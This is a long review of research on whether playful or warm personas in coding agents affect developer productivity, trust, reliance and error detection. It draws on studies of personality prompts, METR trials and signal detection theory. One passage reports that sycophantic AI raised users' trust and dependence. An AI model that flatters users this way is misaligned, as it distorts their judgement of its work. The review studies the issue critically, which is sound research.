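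The experiment is large, and its random assignment allows conclusions about cause and effect, but it has three weaknesses as evidence about playful personas. First, the prompts changed the agents' writing only a little, by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on measures such as enthusiasm and asking permission. With differences that small, a message from a "high" agent would show more of the trait than one from a "low" agent only about 54% of the time. Second, every agent had a high or low setting on all five traits, so the results do not show whether any personality works better than a plain agent. Third, none of the traits is humour, and the three closest to Codex's Friendly passage (extraversion, openness and agreeableness) helped some people and hindered others.

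Ju and Aral founded a company that sells AI personalisation services, so they have a financial interest in concluding that personality matters. They preregistered the study and published their data, which makes the study easier to check.

### Why advertisements are a poor guide to code

Ju and Aral warn that their findings may not extend to coding. An advertisement succeeds if people like it. The raters judged whether its text was "engaging", so an extraverted agent may have raised the score simply by writing lively text. A coding agent's lively writing appears mostly in its conversation with the programmer, where it doesn't help the people who later use the software.

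Raters can also see all of an advertisement at once, while a program can look fine until a customer enters an unusual date, and a change to one file can break another that nobody opened. Conscientiousness lowered the quality of the advertising text, perhaps because careful writing is dull, but in software the same care might lead an agent to test unusual inputs. A weak advertisement also did the teams little harm, since they could submit as many as they liked, whereas a bad code change can stop a whole service.

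The observation about compliant agents seems more likely to carry over to coding. A developer who blames the wrong part of a program needs an agent that disagrees, just as a person with a poor slogan does. It is still unknown whether a playful persona would make an agent more or less likely to disagree.

### Virtual instructors and an empathic tutor

Building a LEGO figure is closer to programming than making an advertisement is, because it has a clear right answer. In the 2026 study *It's All in the Personality*, Mohammed, McCarthy and colleagues had 26 people each build four 12-piece LEGO figures. A human instructor guided them through one figure, and three virtual instructors running on GPT-4o guided them through the others. All three virtual instructors had the human's face and a copy of his voice. One also had his fairly direct personality, another had an "ideal" teacher's personality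 based on earlier research, and participants set the third's personality traits with sliders.

The ideal and customised instructors were more outgoing and offered praise. Participants found them livelier and more stimulating than the human. However, participants took 46% longer with the ideal instructor and 31% longer with the customised one than with the human. Mohammed and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to playful exchanges and exploratory questions, based on their observations and participants' informal comments.

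Their own results make this doubtful. People also took 40% longer with the replica of the human, which was direct and gave brief, neutral feedback, so most of the delay must come from something all the virtual instructors shared, such as less clear instructions. The customised instructor was outgoing, yet it had the shortest times of the three. The researchers do not report a significant difference in time between the virtual instructors, so the study does not show whether playfulness slows people down.

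On average, participants gave the customised instructor nearly the same traits as the ideal one, but they were keener to use the customised one again. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that people valued it because they had designed it. A developer who writes a whimsical instruction file may likewise become attached to the resulting persona, whether or not it improves the work.

The programming study is much smaller. In *Towards More Empathic Programming Environments*, Go, Caliboso and colleagues (2026) gave 11 beginners 30 minutes to write a C program that finds twin primes (pairs of prime numbers that differ by two). Five used an ordinary code editor with ChatGPT. The other six used Ceci, an editor with a built-in chatbot that acknowledged the user's feelings, gave a hint and then explained the error. The chatbot's instructions prohibited it from giving complete solutions.

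Four of the five ChatGPT users said they had finished the program, compared with none of the six Ceci users. The groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the task or how much they felt they had learned, but Ceci users agreed more strongly that the feedback had helped them correct errors. Some liked the encouragement, while others wanted direct answers that were quicker to read.

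A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, even with 11 people, but empathy may not be the cause. Go and colleagues blame technical faults in the prototype and its unfamiliar interface. Ceci also withheld solutions that ChatGPT gave freely, and this difference in working style could explain the result alone. The study mainly shows that users can rate an assistant's feedback as more helpful and still get less done with it.

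### What a person adds to an AI

Knowing how well people and AI work together in general helps in judging how much a personality could improve their joint work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures both augmentation, where a person does better with AI than without it, and synergy, where the two together do better than either alone.

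On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

In one of the experiments, for example, an AI recognised fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, and together they reached 69%. When the task was classifying photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73% but people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

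Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, but newer systems show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI. They did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the researchers regard this finding as exploratory. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included how the AI performed alone, so the second estimate is less certain than the first.

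As coding agents get better at writing code, developers contribute less by writing it and more by knowing what the software is for and noticing when the agent is wrong. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) links the benefit of working with AI to actively questioning it, checking for errors and judging well when to rely on it, rather than passively accepting its answers. A playful agent would probably improve the result only if it led developers to contribute more in these ways.

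### Feeling productive and being productive

Developers who praise playful assistants usually do so because they feel more productive. The research organisation METR has tested how reliable such feelings are, though not with playful agents. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used for each one. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude models of the time.

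The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) reported a second trial with newer tools, in which tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thinks they probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

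Other estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, 349 technical workers typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR suspects that people use AI for many tasks that would not otherwise be worth doing. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the amount of code merged at Anthropic that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues dispute his conclusion.

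The misjudgement found in 2025 is still a reason to doubt the LessWrong post's claim about whimsy and productivity. Developers could be wrong by 39 percentage points about how much time AI had saved them, and even about whether it had saved any, so they could also misjudge the effect of an agent's tone, which is a smaller and less noticeable change. A pleasant manner might make their estimates less accurate, since time often seems to pass more quickly when people enjoy themselves. A developer who has fun with an agent may also finish more small projects without finishing anything more important.

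A trial of playfulness would avoid METR's main difficulty. Researchers could randomly assign each task to a playful or a plain version of the same agent, so nobody would have to work without AI and developers would have less reason to hold tasks back. But the trial would need many tasks. METR's second trial covered more than 800, and its estimate for new recruits still ranged from 15% faster to 9% slower. A trial of that size would probably miss a persona that saved developers 5% of their time, though such a saving would be worthwhile.

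## Trust and reliance

Developers have to decide whether to accept each change an agent proposes, and those who enjoy working with the agent because of its manner may accept too readily. Most experiments on this question asked people what they thought of an agent, and only a few recorded what people did with its answers.

### An attitude and a behaviour

Trust is the user's belief that the agent will do the job well, while reliance is acting on the agent's output. Researchers measure trust by asking users and reliance by observing what they do. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed students about their trust in GitHub Copilot, but chose not to use the share of suggestions students accepted as a measure of trust, because accepting code is a behaviour. Trust and reliance can easily differ. For example, a developer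 with a deadline may merge code they doubt, while a colleague who trusts the agent may still review every line because the company requires it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. For a coding agent, this gives four possible outcomes:

| | Developer accepts the change | Developer rejects the change |
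|---|---|---|
| **Agent is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: good work goes to waste |
| **Agent is wrong** | Over-reliance: a fault gets through | Appropriate rejection |

Reliance is appropriate overall when the developer can tell good changes from bad ones. A high acceptance rate does not show that they can. If nine in ten of an agent's changes are right, a developer who accepts them all unread makes the right decision just as often, but also accepts every faulty one.

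Trust calibration means matching trust to what the agent can do. The right level varies with the task, since an agent may be dependable at renaming functions and poor at changing a live database. To calibrate their trust, developers need signs that vary with the quality of the work, such as test results. A playful tone does not vary with quality, so it could raise or lower developers' trust without helping them decide which changes to trust.

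### The argument that playfulness does harm through trust

The case against playful agents runs as follows:

1. People like a playful agent more than a plain one, and trust it more.
2. The playful agent is no more accurate.
3. When people's trust exceeds an agent's accuracy, they check its work less.
4. More of a playful agent's errors therefore get through.

The argument that playful assistants lead people to miss more faults requires playfulness to raise trust, and the added trust to reduce checking. A correlation between trust and checking is not enough, because people who trust software in general may check less whatever the assistant's tone. Researchers must count missed faults to test the conclusion directly, but they can test each step with simpler experiments.

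### Liking an agent and believing it

People often like lively agents, but they can like an agent without believing what it tells them. Morkes found in the 1990s that people liked computers that joked, and *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) reports that people found extraverted virtual agents, created from human voices, more likeable.

In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality on the Credibility*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) showed 190 people screenshots of chatbots answering questions about a trip to Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the answers to sound high or low in one of the Big Five traits while keeping the facts the same. Participants rated how credible the information was from 1 to 7.

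| Trait of the chatbot | Average credibility when high | Average credibility when low |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 (no reliable difference) |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 |

The three traits closest to Codex's Friendly passage are agreeableness, extraversion and openness. Agreeableness raised credibility, extraversion lowered it and openness made no clear difference, so it is unclear from these results whether people would believe a playful agent more. Extraversion's effect fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers analysed participants' own impressions of all five traits together.

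Some of the differences may be reasonable responses to the answers' content. The conscientious answers averaged 208 words, against 141 for the less conscientious ones, and included more precise instructions, so people had good reason to prefer them. The study measured only attitudes, as participants did not talk to the chatbots or act on the answers.

In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) gave 150 participants up to ten minutes to plan a day in New York with a chatbot whose Big Five traits were all low, all medium or all high. The fifth trait was emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism. Northeastern University's *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* gives examples of replies to a question about culture in Manhattan. The low version simply suggested a Broadway show or the Museum of Modern Art, while the high version began, "Manhattan is like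 a cultural playground! How exciting!"

On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.30 for the low version, 5.79 for the medium one and 5.52 for the high one. According to the abstract, the medium version significantly outperformed both extremes on all six measures, including trust. The detailed results support this against the low version, but the medium version reliably beat the high one only in perceived intelligence and likeability. Adding some personality to a flat chatbot therefore raised trust, while adding more did not raise it further and made the chatbot less likeable. Desai suggested that people dislike a chatbot that tries too hard.

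The exuberant version is the closest to a playful agent, but all five traits changed together, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of joking or tell which trait mattered. Rahman and Desai also measured attitudes, not whether people checked the chatbot's suggestions. Tone did not appear to affect whether people finished the task. In each group, 41 to 45 of the 50 people completed all seven parts of the plan.

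Flattery can also raise trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants had more confidence in a sycophantic model's ability and considered it more moral. The researchers had predicted that such validation would make people want to return to the model, and dependence is one of the effects in the paper's title.

In other experiments, reviewed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), sycophancy reduced trust when it came with cues such as high friendliness, because users saw the constant agreement as inauthentic or manipulative. A playful agent that also praises everything could therefore gain or lose trust because of the praise, and neither result would isolate the effect of its jokes. These findings come from conversational AI. Flattery from a coding agent might lose its effect sooner,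 because a developer who is told that a plan is excellent may soon see it fail a test.

### Fourteen developers and three coding agents

Garg, M and DeLaPena (2026), colleagues at Amazon, tested personality in a coding agent in *Personality-Driven AI Agents*, which they describe as the first exploratory study of this kind. They recruited 14 developers at a large technology company, with an average of 6.2 years of professional experience. The task was to make some code more readable without changing what it did. Each developer did it with three versions of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, in an order that varied between developers.

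The researchers set the personalities in steering files, which contain instructions for the agent's behaviour, much as an AGENTS.md file can. They scored each Big Five trait from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and translated the scores into specific behaviours.

| Profile | Trait scores | Intended behaviour | Developers who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None set | The agent's usual style | 1 |
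| Cautious Guardian | Openness 2, conscientiousness 5, extraversion 2, agreeableness 3, neuroticism 4 | Checks extensively, expresses doubt and warns of risks | 3 |
| Decision Builder | Openness 4, conscientiousness 3, extraversion 4, agreeableness 3, neuroticism 2 | Offers alternatives, sounds confident and proceeds independently | 7 |

One other developer had no clear preference, and two rated all three agents poorly.

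The steering files changed the agent's behavior. In an average session, Cautious Guardian expressed uncertainty 6.8 times and Decision Builder 2.7 times. Developers noticed the difference, especially in how often the agents warned them about risks. All 42 sessions ended with a completed task and passing tests, so none of the personalities kept the agent from finishing these fairly simple tasks.

Average ratings of trust, helpfulness and appropriateness did not differ significantly between the three agents, but with 14 participants, the experiment could have detected only large differences. Individual developers disagreed strongly. Half preferred Decision Builder, but four (29%) considered its confidence reckless and lost trust in it. Another three (21%) found Cautious Guardian's thoroughness excessive. Trust ratings varied much more for Decision Builder (standard deviation 1.28) than for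 Cautious Guardian (0.73).

Garg and colleagues recommend moderate conscientiousness as a default when the agent's developer does not know the user's preferences. The evidence is thin, because they did not test a moderate profile or correct for the number of comparisons they made. They also recommend a more careful agent for live systems than for prototypes. This advice does not depend on the ratings, since mistakes in live systems do more harm.

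The experiment varied caution and confidence, and most of the differences concern working style, such as how many checks the agent runs. The results therefore do not show how developers would respond to humour. The researchers also did not count errors that developers missed, so it is unclear whether the four developers who lost trust in Decision Builder were wrong to do so. Their reaction could have been justified, since an agent that checks less may deserve less trust.

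### Whether extra trust reduces checking

A playful agent is probably no more accurate than a plain one, since fixed personalities have not improved code and Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more errors, but no one has tested this directly. There is more doubt about whether an agent's playful tone leads people to check its work less. Three experiments from 2026 measured what people did as well as what they thought, though none involved code.

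*The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) comes closest to testing playfulness, because its friendly persona used humour. In the study, 57 people stepped through a prepared chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. One version was friendly, with informal language, emojis and humour, such as a remark that filtered coffee is "tastier too!" The other was scientific, with technical terms and statistics. Both versions made the same claims, including one error in three replies, and linked to accurate sources. The researchers recorded visits to the source pages and measured reliance by how often participants' answers to three true-or-false questions agreed with the chatbot.

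The study found no significant difference in reliance, accuracy or trust. People who saw the friendly version loaded the source pages more often, the opposite of what the argument for harm predicts. But they did not click on significantly more different links, so some may have opened the same page repeatedly.

The result for page visits is weak. Two-thirds of the participants clicked no links, while four visited the source pages more than 20 times each. The researchers used Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of a count is about equal to its average once the other factors are accounted for. Across all participants, the average was 3.6 visits but the variance was about 58, so the difference is probably less certain than the analysis suggested.

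The lack of a difference in reliance is also inconclusive. Each person saw only one error, so the evidence on over-reliance consists of 57 answers. The study also compared the humorous persona with a scientific one rather than a plain one. Statistics and technical language may have made the scientific persona persuasive, hiding any effect humour would have had compared with a neutral style.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested more people but varied warmth instead of humour. They gave 199 participants six difficult factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. The warm version added emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" to the same facts, so it also included some praise. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

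Warmth had no significant effect on whether people consulted other sources. Most people did the same thing for all six questions, with 82 visiting ordinary websites every time and 63 never doing so. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to agree with wrong answers. This fits the idea that trust reduces checking, but the researchers did not vary trust. They also measured it after the task, so checking may have influenced how much trust people reported.

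Participants nevertheless agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. In the researchers' model, warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement, so someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer would have about a 67% chance. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from a very small increase to almost four times the odds.

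If this effect is real, a friendly tone can increase over-reliance without reducing checking. People may look at the same evidence but be more willing to trust the chatbot when they are unsure. A company that tracked only whether its developers opened the changed files would miss this.

Warmth also seemed to increase agreement with correct answers by a similar amount, although this result narrowly missed significance. The warm chatbot may therefore have made people more willing to agree in general, not specifically worse at recognising errors. Overall accuracy did not change detectably. Accuracy did not fall significantly even on questions the chatbot got wrong, perhaps because some people who rejected its answer chose another wrong one.

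In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) did not find that warmth increased reliance. They asked 407 people to decide whether a fictional city should set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier. Experts recommended the budget, and an AI assistant then argued against them. The warm version greeted participants with praise and used emojis. Some versions also explained the arguments through the participant's job or hobbies.

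In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Warmth had no detectable effect on how many did so. The neutral assistant without personal references reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to follow it, but warmth did not influence their decisions by increasing trust. Neither side was objectively right, so this experiment measures reliance but cannot distinguish over-reliance from appropriate reliance.

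Two other behavioural studies also give little support to the idea that a sociable manner makes people defer to an AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested panels of three AI advisers and found that a more human-like presentation had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy, though people found the more human-like advisers more useful in a task about dating. The study did not isolate humour. In *Words or Deeds?* (2026), people played games in which they could cooperate with an agent. They cooperated most with an agreeable agent and least with an extraverted one. Cooperating in a game differs from accepting advice, but the result is another sign that agreeableness and extraversion can have opposite effects.

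The evidence that people who trust an assistant more also rely on it more is stronger than the evidence that a friendly tone increases trust. People differ widely in how much they trust an assistant and check its output, and these differences may outweigh the effect of a few emojis or jokes.

### Beyond the first session

A coding assistant's jokes may have less effect on developers who have already seen many like them. In *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use*, Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2022) had 34 people use three stress-tracking chatbots for four days each. The chatbots were scripted to sound introverted, average or extraverted, but participants perceived little difference between the introverted and average ones.

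Most participants (62%) liked the extraverted chatbot best, and some of them called it warm or fun. Others found it "overfamiliar", "annoying" or "unprofessional". However, participants wrote the most to the introverted chatbot, about 16 words more per stressful event than the roughly 36 they wrote to the average one. The increase for the extraverted chatbot was smaller and could have been due to chance. Völkel and colleagues measured preference and engagement, not trust in the chatbot's accuracy, and their four-day study was short compared with months of using a coding agent.

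Shah and colleagues studied trust in a programming tool for longer but did not vary its personality. Their 71 students used Copilot in a lecture, then spent ten days adding a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines. Average trust rose after the lecture and over the whole study. Students attributed this partly to seeing correct output and understanding how Copilot used the surrounding code. Incorrect suggestions were a main reason for losing trust. After the project, many stressed that the tool still needed a competent programmer.

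This suggests that developers' experience of an agent's work may eventually affect their trust more than the agent's manner does. But experience can correct misplaced trust only if developers discover the agent's mistakes. If a fault stays hidden for months, the developer may count the session that produced it as a success and trust the agent more. Any early effect of playfulness on how developers check the agent's work could then last, because they would miss some of the evidence that should have reduced their trust.

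### The user's own personality

The evidence is mixed on whether people trust agents with personalities like their own. If they do, a playful persona might suit playful developers and put off serious ones. *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* found no significant benefit from similar personalities, although users' traits influenced how they saw the agents in general. Völkel and colleagues also found that none of the Big Five traits significantly predicted which chatbot people wanted to use again.

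Rahman and Desai found that the closer a chatbot's traits were to a participant's own, the more the participant tended to trust it, with a correlation of 0.29. However, this may partly reflect the medium chatbot's advantage. On the researchers' measure, the average participant's traits were about 1.8 points from the medium version, 3.4 from the high version and 5.9 from the low one. Most people therefore matched the medium chatbot best, so the correlation alone cannot show whether they trusted it for its similarity or for its moderate tone.

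Research on developers has barely begun. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants*, searched for studies linking users' personalities to their views of language-model tools and found twelve, none about software development. They then surveyed 29 developers at three companies, and 11 of them again about a year later. More extraverted developers reported better experiences with AI in private programming both times. More agreeable developers reported worse experiences at work in the first survey but better ones in the second.

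Wittig and colleagues acknowledge that eleven people are too few for a reliable analysis of five traits at once. Their surveys also covered general experiences with the tools, not trust in a particular persona or the code that developers accepted. The surveys are therefore no basis for using a personality test to assign developers a playful or plain agent. In Ju and Aral's pairing experiment, the pairings affected the quality of advertisements without participants noticing, which is another reason for caution.

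### The cost of an agent that people dislike

Defenders of playful agents can reply that the argument for harm covers only over-reliance. A developer who dislikes an agent may under-rely on it by rejecting good work, doing tasks by hand or not reading its messages. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its correct answers. In Garg and colleagues' study, some developers found the cautious agent's thoroughness excessive, and they might have stopped using it in daily work. If a light tone made a careful agent more bearable, it could reduce under-reliance.

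Whether this would be worthwhile depends on the costs. Let *p* be the share of an agent's changes that are right. Suppose a playful tone raises the developer's acceptance of right changes by *a* and of wrong changes by *b*. If rejecting a good change costs *U* and accepting a bad one costs *O*, playfulness reduces the total cost when

*p* × *a* × *U* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *O*

In a hypothetical case, an assistant suggests 100 code changes, of which 90 are right. If the developer's acceptance rate rises from 80% to 90% for right changes and from 30% to 40% for wrong ones, the developer accepts nine more right changes and one more wrong one. This is a benefit if the wrong change does less harm than rejecting nine right ones would, as might be true in a prototype. It is harmful if the wrong change corrupts customer records.

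The more accurate an agent is, the stronger the case for accepting more of its changes, because fewer of the additional ones are wrong. But the faults that remain may be harder to find and take more work to fix. Regardless of accuracy, increasing trust in general is a crude way to correct under-reliance. Clear test results or a precise statement of what the agent has not checked could help developers accept more good changes without accepting more bad ones.

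The reply also depends on people preferring the playful agent. Some of Degachi and colleagues' participants found the friendly persona's informality off-putting and inappropriate for health advice, and Völkel and colleagues' participants had similar complaints about the extraverted chatbot. A developer who finds an agent's jokes tiresome may start to skim its messages, and could then miss a warning that would have been easy to see in a plain report.

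## Error detection

Error detection is the share of an agent's faults that the developer notices before they do damage. A playful agent could lower this share even if developers trusted it no more than a plain one, because its jokes might distract them or put them in too good a mood to check for faults. It could also raise the share if developers read its lively reports more closely. Most of the relevant research is about programmers, surgeons and students, none of whom were working with a playful machine.

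### Noticing a fault and objecting to it

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a reviewer might let a faulty change through. It starts from four possible outcomes. Objecting to a faulty change is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Objecting to a good change is a false alarm. Accepting a good change is called a "correct rejection" because the reviewer rightly rejects the idea that it has a fault.

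In the theory, every change arouses some degree of suspicion. Faulty changes arouse more on average, but some good changes look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The reviewer objects when suspicion passes a certain threshold. If *H* is the share of faulty changes the reviewer objects to and *A* is the share of good changes the reviewer objects to, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*A*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*A*)]

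The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the reviewer tells faulty changes from good ones. The threshold, *c*, measures how reluctant the reviewer is to object. The table below uses invented figures for 100 changes, 10 of them faulty.

| Reviewer | Faulty changes caught (of 10) | Good changes wrongly flagged (of 90) | Sensitivity *d*′ | Threshold *c* |
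|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 | 9 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Less willing to object | 6 | about 5 | 1.81 | 0.65 |
| Sees faults less well | 6 | about 14 | 1.26 | 0.38 |

The second and third reviewers miss the same number of faults, so a researcher who counted only misses could not tell them apart. But they need different help. A team could ask the second reviewer, who is reluctant to raise doubts, to mention every one. The same request would make the third reviewer flag even more good changes, so clearer reports or better tests would help that reviewer more.

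Playfulness could affect either a developer's threshold for reporting errors or their sensitivity to them. A developer who enjoys the banter may not want to spoil it by objecting, which would raise the threshold. A joke that distracts them from a warning would lower sensitivity. Developers can also miss errors because they never open the changed files, so researchers have to record what people read as well as what they decide.

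### How many more faults get through

Suppose again, for illustration, that 10 of an agent's 100 changes are faulty. A developer who catches 70% of them lets three through. If a playful manner lowers the catch rate to 60%, four get through. To bring that back to three, the agent's fault rate would have to fall from 10% to 7.5%, since 7.5 × 0.4 = 3. No fixed persona in the experiments on code quality produced an improvement that large.

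In the same example, a playful style could also improve error detection. If the playful agent's reports are easier to read and the developer catches 80% of the faults, only two get through. That agent could introduce 15 faults per 100 changes and still leave no more undetected than the plain one.

A change of ten percentage points in the detection rate matters more when the developer is already careful. A fall from 95% to 85% would triple the number of undetected faults, from 0.5 to 1.5 per 100 changes. An agent's manner might therefore have its most serious effects in teams that review code well.

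### How well developers catch faults in AI-written code

In 2022, Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant ran on an OpenAI model that is now obsolete, so the result is weak evidence about the code that current agents write, but their users may still be overconfident.

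In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Each developer chose a task, such as letting users update their profiles on a website. The instructions did not mention security, but developers could overlook it in any of the tasks.

Only two of the 14 caught security problems that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that the agent's code took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a type of attack he had not considered. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had problems.

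These developers had just discussed security in the interview, and most rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10. Yet few if any of them mentioned security in their first prompt (the paper gives the number as none in one passage and implies two in another). Experience did not predict who would catch the problems, though the sample was too small to settle this. In signal detection terms, many of the developers were not yet judging whether something was a flaw, because they were checking whether the feature worked.

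The figure of two in 14 counts people rather than faults, so it is not a hit rate, and the study had no comparison group working without AI. One developer also said he would not have been satisfied with the same code in his real job. Bappy and colleagues did not vary the agent's tone, so their study shows only how much room there is for tone to improve or worsen error detection.

In one experiment, Serafini and colleagues altered ChatGPT's answers to include insecure code. Developers often accepted this code, including an outdated hashing method, but used less of it when they received security prompts and guidelines. Direct reminders can therefore improve detection without changing the assistant's personality.

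Spending more time on checking may not be enough to catch errors. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 76 participants labelled recordings of their own programming sessions. Those who used AI focused more on creating code and on evaluating and verifying the results than those who did not. The researchers assigned people who rarely or never used AI to the group without it, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

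#### Automation bias and rare faults

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or adequately weighing evidence against it. It leads to errors of omission, when people overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow bad advice. Bappy and colleagues note that the bias tends to grow stronger when a tool performs well on average, which makes its occasional failures harder to notice.

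People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's group later attributed much of this increase to people becoming more reluctant to report a target when they rarely find one.

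Developers may face the same difficulty as coding agents improve. If an agent makes a mistake in only one of every 100 changes, its user gets very little practice in objecting. This would happen with a plain agent too, but a playful manner would add to the problem if it made people even slightly more reluctant to object.

### Good moods and programming

Jokes could improve error detection by putting developers in a better mood, if happy programmers are better at solving problems. The best-known evidence for this comes from Graziotin, Wang and Abrahamsson (2014), in *Happy software developers solve problems better*. They asked 42 computer science students how often they had felt pleasant and unpleasant emotions in the past four weeks. The students then played the Tower of London, a puzzle in which players plan how to rearrange discs. The happier group scored 0.20 on average and the less happy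 group 0.14, a large difference of 0.91 standard deviations.

The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The difference appeared only when Graziotin and colleagues split the students at the median happiness score. They found no significant relationship when they used the full range of scores. The puzzle score was also a ratio of progress to planning time, so a student who started quickly could outscore one who solved just as many puzzles after more thought, whereas haste is not an advantage in code review.

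The study measured the students' existing mood without trying to change it, so it cannot show that cheering people up would help. It also involved no code. *A theory on individual characteristics of successful coding challenge solvers* compared scores from the same happiness questionnaire with performance on a real coding challenge and found a correlation of 0.055, which is practically zero.

Khan, Brinkman and Hierons (2010), in *Do moods affect programmers' debug performance?*, tried to change programmers' moods with film clips. In an online experiment, 72 programmers, most of them professionals, watched a clip and then answered six timed multiple-choice questions about short pieces of code. The clips differed in how pleasant they were and in arousal, meaning how alert and energetic they made viewers feel.

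Arousal affected how many questions programmers finished in time. Among those who saw pleasant clips, programmers who saw an arousing one finished 4.59 questions, compared with 3.03 for those who saw a calming one. The arousing clip did not clearly increase the number of correct answers (*p* = 0.06). Pleasantness had no significant effect, but that comparison involved fewer than 40 people and could have missed a modest one. *Moods and programmers' performance* (Khan, Hierons and Brinkman, 2007), an earlier report by the same team, also found no significant effect of pleasantness, but it has the same design and number of programmers and may describe the same data.

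In a second experiment, 19 people traced algorithms by hand for at least 16 minutes, followed an exercise video for about two minutes and then continued tracing. Their first answers after the exercise were better than their last ones before it, but the improvement soon faded. They felt more alert and happier after exercising, and no comparison group simply rested, so alertness, happiness or the break could have caused the improvement.

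If these results carry over to coding agents, a pleasant joke would help only if it also made a bored developer more alert, so a gentle pun might help less than a short walk. Khan and colleagues also warn that too much arousal may harm performance.

### Good moods and scepticism

Other psychologists have found that good moods make people easier to fool. In *On being happy and gullible* (2008), Joseph Forgas and Rebekah East used films to put participants in a happy, neutral or sad mood, then showed them video clips of people denying a theft. Some were lying, and all had been promised cinema tickets if viewers believed them. Sad participants were more sceptical and better at detecting the lies.

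The alternative to a playful agent is a plain one, which presumably leaves developers in a neutral mood, so the important comparison is between happy and neutral people. *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*, a later review by Forgas, reports that neither group detected guilt better than chance and that only sad participants did. This is stronger evidence that sadness helps detection than that happiness harms it.

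A newer experiment in the same review is less favourable to happiness. Forgas and two colleagues asked people to judge meaningless sentences, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". People in a good mood found more meaning in them than people in a neutral or sad mood. The happy participants also read faster and remembered fewer details. A signal detection analysis showed that they were worse than sad participants at telling correct from misleading information, so their mood had done more than change how readily they accepted information as correct.

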